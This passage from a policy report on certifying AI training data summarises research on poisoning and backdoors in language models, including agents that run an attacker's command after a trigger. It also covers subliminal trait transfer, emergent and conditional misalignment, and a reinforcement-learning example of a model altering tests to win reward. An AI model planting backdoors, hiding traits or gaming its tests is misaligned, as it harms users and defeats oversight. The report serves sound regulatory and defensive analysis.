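Other researchers have tried to override the effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested the same general approach in midtraining, the last part of pre-training, on models from the Gemma and GLM families. The approach improved behaviour in favourable conditions but carried over inconsistently to behaviour the researchers had not demonstrated directly. Small amounts of conflicting data later in training could cancel the improvement. Most of these experiments used one fairly simple scenario and one run for each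 condition, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. But if a small amount of later data can cancel it, a certificate for the pre-training data would be very weak evidence of the finished model's attitudes.

### Is cleaner data safer?

Reducing the dangerous knowledge in training data seems to make a model safer. The evidence on insults and other abuse is less simple, though people who want governments to certify training data often assume that reducing harmful material makes a model safer.

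*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a series of models with increasing amounts of toxic text. After pre-training, the models trained on more toxic text produced more of it. They were also better at recognising it, and their internal representations of toxicity were less mixed up with those of other things. This lets engineers suppress toxicity later with less effect on everything else. Toxicity was easier to reduce in the models trained on toxic text, though too much of it seemed to reverse the benefit.

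O'Brien and colleagues discuss this result and a similar one, in which models trained on data without harmful content were sometimes easier to trick, even after safety training. They suspect that the difference between knowledge and tendencies explains these results. A recipe is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that has never seen it cannot easily work it out. Rudeness needs no special information, so a model can be rude without having read much abuse, and it may need to know what rudeness looks like to avoid it reliably.

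That is still a hypothesis, and the case for keeping harmful material does not extend to every subject. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data filtered to remove medical content learned to refuse the medical questions they should refuse better than unfiltered models did, although one might expect a model that knows no medicine to have trouble recognising such questions.

A government could therefore defend a limit on hazardous technical material by citing experiments in which removing it made models less capable of harm. A strict limit on toxic text would be harder to defend as a safety measure, because the dataset with the least toxic text might produce the model that is hardest to correct. Nobody has yet worked out how much toxic text is best.

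## Model behaviour that inspecting the data cannot reveal

A dataset can meet every certification criterion and still produce a model that misbehaves. Harmful items may be too few to affect a pass rate, or they may look harmless to a reader. A model can also learn a much broader lesson than any single example contains, and much of its behaviour comes from what happens after the inspection.

### A few documents among billions

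A sample of 4,000 items would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents among a billion. The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, whose team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The study tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Earlier studies had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text.

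The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, with the largest getting over 20 times as much as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to teach each model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the attack worked at every model size.

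Those 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data (420,000 tokens out of 260 billion) and 0.0035% of the smallest's. A rule that 96% of tokens must be free of faults would allow 10.4 billion bad tokens in the larger dataset, about 25,000 times as many as the attack needed. A much stricter limit of 0.001% would reject the small dataset and accept the large one, although both produce a model with the same backdoor. A large enough dataset can contain 250 poisoned documents and stay below whatever percentage a government picks. A limit on the number of poisoned documents would make more sense, but an inspector would have to find them to enforce it.

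The behaviour in these experiments, writing gibberish, was very simple and more of a nuisance than a danger. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues taught models to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned others to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the team did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic post-training.

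Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean post-training, ending with reinforcement learning, to turn the models into agents that issue commands on a user's computer.

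The backdoor survived. The researchers gave the largest agent 32 attempts at each test request. It ran the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was text that could appear in an ordinary request, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Smaller models were less vulnerable. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never misbehaved and did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so a tester who did not know the trigger would probably have passed them.

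However, this attack used about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests, down from 20%, though they tried this in only one training run. Inspectors are more likely to find some of the documents when there are 500,000 of them. If these were of average length, a random sample of 4,000 would contain about four. The dataset would still have a pass rate of 99.9%, and the inspectors might mistake the four for ordinary technical text.

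In other experiments, the amount of poisoned data needed varied with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden habit in an agent's use of tools. Backdoors never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and became common from about 1,000, however much clean data there was. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a general liking for a person, country or religion in *Phantom Transfer*, and found that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples.

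Post-training sometimes reduces the effect of poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) added poisoned public discussions to the pretraining data, which made models more likely to favour one named entity over another. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of this shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. A certifier therefore cannot treat 250 poisoned documents as a general threshold, and nobody has published a threshold for complicated behaviour in a model of commercial size.

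### Data that looks harmless

An inspector who happened to draw a document full of gibberish would at least see that something was wrong. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues described a way for a model to pass on a trait through data in which a reader can find nothing wrong at all. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

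1. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal.
2. They had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Software threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

Before training, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its usual instructions. When the researchers replaced those instructions in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%.

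Cloud and colleagues found that this works when the teacher and the student come from the same original model. When they trained one company's model on numbers from another company's model, the effect almost disappeared. Their mathematical explanation is that, under certain conditions, a student that learns to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves closer to the teacher in general if both began with the same parameters.

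A toy model with one parameter, h, shows how a student model can pick up a teacher model's liking for owls by training only on its number answers. Suppose the model answers a number question with 3h, and the strength of its liking for owls is 2h. Teacher and student both start with h = 1. Training the teacher to like owls more raises its h to 1.2, so its answer to the number question rises from 3 to 3.6. The student can learn to answer 3.6 only by raising its own h to 1.2, which also raises its liking for owls from 2 to 2.4. A student of different origin might use separate parameters for numbers and owls, so it could learn to answer 3.6 without changing its liking for owls.

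Nobody could tell from reading a number such as 3.6 whether training on it would give a model a liking for owls, because that depends on the parameters of the model being trained. The same file could be harmless to one developer's model and change another's, so a certificate for the file alone could not establish whether it is safe to train on.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared starting point matters. They trained thousands of small student models on numbers from biased teacher models and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models.

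| Teacher and student | Students that favoured the animal more than any control did | Median rise in the probability of naming it, among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it is much stronger with one. Most of these experiments concerned animals and used very small models. The strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that the student models' language degraded.

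Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on. It also weakened when the student's instructions in the test differed from those in training. Without the usual instructions, the student with a preference for wolves mentioned them in only 12.9% of its answers. Tang and colleagues found the effect when they trained all the parameters, though in a different model. The effect may well be too fragile to matter for most products, but a certifier who had only the numbers could not tell whether it was.

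A liking for wolves is fairly harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which models passed on abilities and backdoors in the same way. Draganov and colleagues passed hidden preferences between models from different companies, using short, innocent-looking answers to everyday questions. They tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, including having another model rewrite every answer, and none reliably stopped the transfer. The main filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the filtering model exactly how the attack worked.

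A model can acquire a trait even from data that no biased model wrote. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a technique that selects existing examples by how well they agree with a biased model. Every example in such a dataset could be genuine, harmless and properly licensed. The trait comes from the choice of examples, so an inspector who examined them one at a time would have no reason to reject any.

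### How far provenance and sealed pipelines help

If inspectors cannot recognise harmful data by reading it, they can check who supplied it. They can also require a sealed pipeline, in which nobody can add or change data between the source and the training run without leaving a record. Signed fingerprints and checks on the training run would provide much of this.

These measures help considerably against poisoning when a dataset is small and comes from a few accountable suppliers. An attacker who can only post on the web cannot add text to a collection of licensed textbooks, and a sealed pipeline makes it hard for an employee to add 250 documents after the inspection. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text.

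The protection is weaker for a large general collection. Any poison already in the data when the certifier seals the pipeline stays there. Attackers can also tamper with reputable sources. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pre-training dataset. That is nearly three times the share that Hu and colleagues used in their main experiment. A developer who excluded every source that strangers can edit would lose much of the web.

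Provenance records can also reduce the risk of hidden traits if they name the model that wrote each synthetic example. A certifier could then refuse data from any teacher that shares a starting point with the student, which would rule out the strongest form of the effect but not the weaker transfer between unrelated models. The certifier could also test the teacher, but in some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents expressed the preference. To certify synthetic data properly, an inspector might therefore have to examine the model that wrote it, that model's training data, and perhaps another model that wrote some of that training data.

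Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with statistical tests of the whole dataset and audits of the finished model. In their own audits, simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" revealed something odd in every test of a model with a hidden preference that needed no trigger, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Better tools may come, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* presents a method that identifies a hidden trait from the changes in the student's parameters. An inspector can use it without the data, but needs the trained model.

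### Lessons broader than any example

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although the new training data contained nothing of the kind. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the technology news site The Decoder that the model gave such answers to neutral questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

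Two control datasets helped to show what had caused the change:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant supplies | Broad misbehaviour in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with code | Flawed code, no warning | Yes |
| Secure | Help with code | Sound code | No |
| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code | No |

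An inspector who checked the answers for security flaws would give the insecure and educational datasets the same score, yet only the insecure one produced a model that praised Nazis. Checking both datasets against a list of hateful or dangerous statements would find no matches. A single item from the insecure dataset is unremarkable, because programmers make such mistakes every day. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational request made the difference by giving the assistant an innocent reason for its answer.

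Weak clues can add up, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that the assistant is malicious at one in 1,000. Suppose also that a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a careless one to give any of these flawed answers. Each answer then doubles the odds that the assistant is malicious. After ten answers the odds are about even, and after 20 they are over 1,000 to one. If the user asked for flawed code, any assistant would supply it, so the odds would not change. Models do not carry out this calculation, but training adds up small signals from many examples. The Decoder reports that training on 500 different examples caused little misbehaviour, while training on 6,000 caused a great deal.

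Checking items one by one would still catch some datasets of this kind. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on separate datasets of wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, each of which made it broadly misaligned. A doctor would reject most of the bad health advice. But subtly wrong answers, which a tired reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

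The same data can also affect different models differently. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. A regulator who tested the dataset on a small proxy model would probably have found nothing wrong.

Even for one model, the result depended on when the engineers stopped training. After eight of about 40 training steps, a run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, had learned 93% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. By the end, it scored three points lower on a ten-point scale of good behaviour than the same model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. The certificate for the data would have been the same either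 way. Stopping early did not work for models trained on reckless medical advice, because all 12 became misaligned before they had learned most of the task.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing in plenty of good data, another obvious remedy, can hide the fault instead of removing it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to put its answers into a coding template. In another experiment, a fifth of the data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave a harmless answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to one who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

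The educational dataset was also less safe than it first appeared. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on it misbehaved a small part of the time when told that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions resembled the training data, and near 0% otherwise. The effect was tiny in GPT-4o. A certifier who required a low share of bad examples and good results on standard questions could still approve a model that misbehaves in the setting where its users work.

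### Behaviour that forms outside the dataset

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, which it produces after the dataset has been inspected. Suppose it tries a programming task 1,000 times, and a program rewards every attempt that passes a set of tests. Five attempts pass because the model has altered the tests. Training makes such attempts more likely, so the next 1,000 may include 50 of them, and later batches may include hundreds. The model has learned to cheat from examples that no person wrote or approved. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which learning to cheat for rewards led to broad misalignment, even though the content was harmless.

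A certifier could look for such loopholes before training and sample the recorded attempts afterwards. Sampling would be useful, but it would cover only one training run, and a second run with the same tasks would produce different attempts.

In some training methods, important information lies outside the text that an inspector would read. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a text, and the teacher model supplies a probability for every possible next token at each point. Tang and colleagues used models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token of text came with about 50,000 probabilities. They removed any text that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal. The preference still passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, though an inspector could have read all the text without finding it.

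Other companies can change a model after it is trained. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 techniques for doing this. Some, such as fine-tuning, change the model's parameters. Others change only what the model reads, such as the system instructions that a company places before every conversation or the documents that a search program retrieves.

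| Influence on behaviour | When it takes effect | What a certifier could inspect beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text and prepared fine-tuning examples | During training | The data itself |
| Reinforcement learning | During training | The tasks and scoring rules |
| Fine-tuning by another company | After release | Nothing, unless that company submits its data |
| System instructions | In every conversation | The current wording |
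| Retrieved documents | When the user asks something | The list of permitted sources |
| Tools | When the model acts | The list of tools and what each may do |

A certificate for a fixed dataset covers only the first row. It can support claims about where the data came from, what it contains and how accurate it is. If much of a product's behaviour comes from the other rows, users may learn little about how the product will behave from the certificate, even if it is entirely correct.

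Small changes in system instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with an added instruction meant to limit the damage. The resulting models gave misaligned answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI", an instruction that had no such effect on the original model. Retrieved documents can supply dangerous knowledge that a developer has filtered out of the training data, and can also contain the trigger for a backdoor. Tools affect how much harm a fault can do. A chatbot with a backdoor might write gibberish, while an agent with access to a computer might run an attacker's program. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, whatever data it was trained on.

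None of these three influences changes the model's parameters, so a customer who compared the model's fingerprint with the certified one would find a match and might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, but regulators must decide which changes are large enough to matter. Under the EU AI Act, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can take on some of the original provider's duties. For this, the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models use a threshold of one-third of the computing used in the original training. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg, who argue that this threshold may miss techniques that alter behaviour substantially with very little computing.

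Ordinary fine-tuning can also fall far below the threshold of a third of the original training compute, even when it turns a well-behaved model into a misaligned one. If each of the 6,000 examples of insecure code had 1,000 tokens, the whole set would have 6 million. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, a third of the original compute would be enough to train on about 333 billion tokens, more than 50,000 times as many.

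A certifier could borrow an approach from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a plan describing in advance how it may change the model. A certificate could list the permitted kinds of later training and the tests required after each, and lapse if the company did anything else. This would work only if the plans were specific. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of submissions to the agency, which found that companies often left out technical details needed to judge how reliable a model was and how it had changed.

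## Certificates limited to health data or hazardous biological data

General training data is hard to certify partly because it has no single purpose. Health records and data on dangerous viruses have clearer uses and hazards, so governments can write more precise criteria for them. The European Union is introducing a label to help researchers find high-quality health data, whereas some biosecurity researchers propose grading virus data to keep the most informative data away from most people.

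### The European label for health data

The European Union's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space requires hospitals, registries and other "data holders" to let outsiders reuse health data for approved purposes, including training and testing AI. Applicants need a permit from a national health data access body. They then analyse the records on a secure system and can download only non-personal data from it.

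Article 78 creates a "data quality and utility label" for these datasets. Where applicable, it must cover:

- **Documentation:** the data's source, format and standards, and a dictionary that explains each variable.
- **Technical quality:** completeness, uniqueness, accuracy, validity, timeliness and consistency.
- **Quality management:** how mature the holder's processes are, including audits and checks for bias.
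- **Coverage:** the period, the population, how representative the sample is, and how long the average person stays in the data.
- **Access:** how soon new records enter the dataset, and how soon a user with a permit receives them.
- **Changes:** what the holder has merged, added or linked.

The section on coverage addresses representativeness, which South Korea's certificate does not measure. It also helps developers rule out unsuitable data. For example, if the average patient stays in a dataset for only six months, developers can't use it to train a model to predict who will be alive in five years.

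Data holders apply the label themselves, so it is closer to a disclosure subject to inspection than to a certificate from an independent examiner. The label is mandatory if EU or national public funding supported the collection and processing of the data, and optional otherwise. Data holders must give the access body enough documentation to verify the label, and a company that fails to do so can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The body has to assess a dataset only if it has reason to think the label is inaccurate, and it must then revoke the label if the data falls short.

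The label also has no pass mark. According to the regulation's preamble, a dataset that meets none of the requirements should receive the lowest grade and still be available. This is sensible for health research, because a low-quality registry of a rare disease may be the only one that exists.

The European Commission has until March 26, 2027 to decide what the label will look like and how it will work. Most of the rules on reuse apply from March 2029, and those for genetic and clinical trial data from March 2031. The Commission must take Article 10 of the AI Act into account, so the maker of a high-risk medical system may be able to use the label as part of its evidence, but would still have to show that the data suits its system.

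### How QUANTUM scores a dataset

An EU-funded project called QUANTUM is developing the label. CORDIS's *Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured* reports that by mid-2025 the project had agreed on measures and thresholds, built a labelling tool and tried it in a small pilot. According to Proietti Mercuri, Bernal Delgado and colleagues, the experts had started with 54 candidate dimensions of quality and narrowed them down by the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's earlier answers. QUANTUM's *Deliverable 1.1 Specification of the data sets' quality and utility label* (2025) describes how online surveys then helped set the weight of each measure and the boundaries between grades.

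*Measuring the Quality of Datasets* lists 15 measures from a 2024 version of the specification. Three are quantities: the share of the eligible population in the dataset, how closely that population matches the expected one, and the average wait for access. The other 12 are yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether a document exists.

Suppose a regional registry has records of 8,000 of the 10,000 people there who have had breast cancer. Some of its answers might be:

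| Measure | Registry's answer |
|---|---|
| Share of the eligible population in the dataset | 80% |
| Match between observed and expected population | Close, except for women over 80 |
| Average wait for access | 60 days |
| Is the source documented? | Yes |
| Is the accuracy documented? | Yes, an audit found 12% of tumour stages wrong |
| Is the completeness documented? | No |

QUANTUM's actual weights vary, but if each of the 12 yes-or-no questions were worth one point and the registry answered yes to ten, it would score 83% on that part. It would get the same score if the audit had found only 1% of tumour stages wrong. A registry with almost perfect records would lose a point if it had no audit. A developer who wants to predict survival from tumour stage would therefore have to read the audit as well as the grade. *Measuring the Quality of Datasets* makes the same criticism and suggests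 that its own indicators, which measure the data directly, could be the basis for QUANTUM's ratings.

QUANTUM asks about documents for practical reasons. *Landscape analysis towards data quality and utility labelling* (2026) found 66 data-quality tools and widely varying practice among European institutions. QUANTUM's *DQU Guidelines* therefore give examples of how to assess each dimension but do not require any one method, and the QUANTUM labelling tool invites holders to use their "own practices", so two registries could earn the same grade in quite different ways. Self-assessment also depends on the staff's skills. *Europe faces health data quality skills gap* describes a survey that found substantial gaps in skills and training, although it had only 64 responses, from 44 institutions in 18 countries.

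*Deliverable 3.1. Assessment report on the implementation process*, by Belien, Boiten and colleagues, describes how QUANTUM tested the tool with more data holders between April and December 2025. The CANCERLESS dataset, from a study of cancer prevention among homeless people in several countries, was due to take part. According to *Multisource Coherence Analysis of the First European Multicenter Cohort Study*, the pilot would assess qualities the researchers had not yet checked, such as consistency and correctness. Coverage may be the hardest quality to measure for such a dataset, because nobody has a complete list of homeless people to compare it with.

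Cancer registries can be checked against better outside evidence. *CancerWatch* describes a European project that combines QUANTUM's label with automated checks for implausible values and comparisons of new cases with deaths. If a region records 100 deaths from a cancer over several years but only 80 new cases, its registry has probably missed some patients. This comparison examines the data itself, and it works because another office registers deaths independently.

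### Reviewing the device instead of the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines training data but does not certify it. A company applies to sell a particular device for a stated medical use, such as finding signs of breast cancer in mammograms. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asks companies to describe where their data came from, how well it represents the intended patients, how they established the correct answers, and how they kept the test data separate from the training data. The FDA considers this information together with the device's test results when deciding whether to authorise the device. A second company that trains a different device on the same mammograms has to go through its own review.

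Reviewers can accept or reject a device based on how it does on independent tests, even when the quality of its training data would suggest the opposite decision. They do not have to infer how a model will behave from a dataset's grade. However, their review of the data does not produce a label that later developers can use, and they depend on what companies tell them, which is often incomplete.

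A government could have both the FDA's approach and the European label. The FDA's approach offers patients more protection, since a dataset can't hurt them until it is used in a device. The European label is more useful earlier, when a developer is deciding which of 50 registries to apply to.

### Biosecurity levels for virus data

Some developers of biological AI models leave data on dangerous viruses out of training. The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. But researchers who fine-tuned it on human viruses made it better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. One developer leaving data out achieves little if anyone can download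 the data and fine-tune the model on it.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, therefore propose controlling the data before AI developers can get it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that biological models have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request, so the safeguards have to come from outside the model.

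Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it. Despite the similar name, these levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs, download limits and software that looks for unusual activity |
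| 2 | Data linking viruses to traits such as which species they infect, for families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users with hardware keys; hidden watermarks in the data |
| 3 | Data linking viruses to traits such as spread, severity and resistance to treatment, for families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use; work inside a trusted research environment |
| 4 | Data on variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance; the same environment with closer monitoring |

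In a trusted research environment, approved users send their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already work this way in England's OpenSAFELY, and the European Health Data Space will use similar systems. These environments do not yet handle large AI training runs, which need far more computing power. For the most hazardous data, operators would also stop developers from taking out the trained model's parameters.

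Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The rules would name virus families, types of experiment and quantities of data, so that scientists would not have to argue over vague wording. A lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal. The paper draws on the experience of the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide requests for human genetic data and whose decisions some scientists find arbitrary. The rules would also bind private laboratories, which many existing US research rules do not.

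Good documentation and informative measurements count in a dataset's favour under the European label, but they can also make virus data more hazardous. A virus's genome alone would usually be at level 1. Adding measurements of how well each variant infects human cells could move the file to level 3. Governments will therefore sometimes have to choose between improving the quality of biological data for AI and limiting its misuse.

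European law already contains an example of this conflict. From March 2029, the Health Data Space regulation will require data holders to share data on pathogens that affect human health. It also requires holders of non-personal health data to provide it through open databases with unrestricted access, and a virus genome is usually not personal data. An access body must consider security risks before it issues a permit, but nobody needs a permit to use an open database. The regulation therefore appears to require some laboratories to publish data that the five-level scheme would restrict.

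### Who supports the levels, and who has doubts

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more narrowly, as support for data controls from participants in a biotechnology conference, so it may not cover all five levels. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, supports managed access to high-risk pathogen data. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) also proposes managed access, partly because American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that restricted data can still be findable and reusable.

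*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic critique, argues that the scheme needs fast exceptions for outbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but somebody has to decide when an outbreak is significant. Scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020, but the World Health Organization did not declare an international emergency until January 30. If the exception had depended on that declaration, vaccine designers without approved access could have lost 19 days.

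The boundaries between levels may also be in the wrong places. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what viruses do are much more useful to a dangerous model than sequences alone, but they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If sequences are enough, levels 2 to 4 will restrict data that a dangerous model doesn't need. The rules would also apply only to new data, and a great many virus sequences are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues call their taxonomy a set of hypotheses and want researchers to test it by training models with and without each type of data.

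The US government has so far concentrated on later steps, when someone tries to turn a design into an organism. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that a July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain countries. A November 5, 2026 policy requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check the customer and the sequence. This certificate applies to a company that makes a physical product, and inspectors can test the company by placing suspicious orders. It would still work if a model had learned from data that no regulator knew about, but buyers without federal funding would not have to use certified suppliers.

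A bill in Congress, S. 4069, would have a federal agency set standards to make certain biological datasets ready for AI. Its purpose is closer to that of the European label than to that of the five levels.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

These schemes are easier to design because more is known at the start. The FDA knows what a device is for, and a European access body knows the purpose stated on each permit. Doctors can eventually find out whether a patient had cancer, and virologists can measure whether a mutation helps a virus infect cells. The FDA and laboratory safety committees also have years of experience, although European countries are still setting up their access bodies and the Pathogen Data Board is only a proposal.

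A government could reuse parts of these health and biological data certificates for general training data. A label with grades and no pass mark would let developers compare collections of text, and a duty to keep evidence for each statement on the label would make false statements riskier. But the section on coverage would be hard to fill in, because a web collection has no eligible population to measure coverage against.

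Restricting access would be harder still. Only specialists with costly equipment can produce detailed measurements of viruses, so a regulator can reach most of them and have them classify their data before they collect it, but it cannot do the same with the billions of people who write web pages. Specialists can also classify a virus dataset by the experiment that produced it, whereas developers have to find hazardous text by its meaning, as *Deep Ignorance* did with a keyword filter. A company that trained a chatbot in an environment that prevents the parameters from leaving could not release the model for download.

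The proposal's supporters do not claim that it would make chatbots safe. Axios reports that their concern is not with off-the-shelf chatbots, and *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) discusses general-purpose and biology-specific models separately. But the two kinds are becoming harder to separate. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists are rapidly combining biological models with general-purpose models and AI agents. An agent whose training data contained no virus sequences could operate a biological model trained on millions of them, and a certificate for the agent's data would not mention the biological model.

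## Datasets that governments build, fund or open

Governments can also improve training data by supplying it. They hold weather records, court judgments and maps that few companies could collect, and they can pay for data that the market would not produce. They have to decide what is good enough to release, so most of their data programmes include some quality check. South Korea and China have gone furthest towards turning that check into a certificate.

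### China's high-quality datasets

China had about 120,000 "high-quality datasets" at the end of June 2026, totalling more than 1,565 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). A year earlier it had about 35,000, according to official guidelines cited in Hoffman's *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026). The National Data Administration, a government agency set up in 2023, runs the programme and publishes the count.

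The National Data Administration chooses the fields and mostly lets others choose the data. Its June 2026 plan covers 19 sectors, such as healthcare and farming, and five newer areas, such as self-driving vehicles. The April draft, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), had 18 sectors. The final version added social credit, the system in which authorities record whether companies and people obey laws and honour contracts.

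Local governments collect requests for data from companies. Beijing's list of wanted datasets, *高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), gives each dataset's intended use and required quality. One set of robot recordings must give the position of a moving arm to within a millimetre, and no more than 2% of the data may be faulty. Another set must have labels that are 99% accurate. These criteria are much easier to certify than a general demand for "quality", because each comes from a buyer with a particular robot to train. Some entries are vaguer and require only consistent content and accurate labels.

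In August 2025, the national standards committee on data issued four technical documents on how to build, format, classify and evaluate a dataset. The committee's slides summarise them (SAC/TC609, 2025). The committee issues such documents when industry needs guidance quickly or when a subject is too new for a national standard.

The classification has three levels. An encyclopaedia article about power stations would belong in a general dataset, an engineering paper in an industry general dataset, and one plant's maintenance logs in an industry-specific dataset. Classifiers look at seven features, including the source, the expertise of the people who labelled the data, and the harm that publication could do. They rate the first two levels as low in sensitivity and the third as high. Outsiders are therefore least likely to see the industry-specific data, from which a model would learn the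 most about running a power station.

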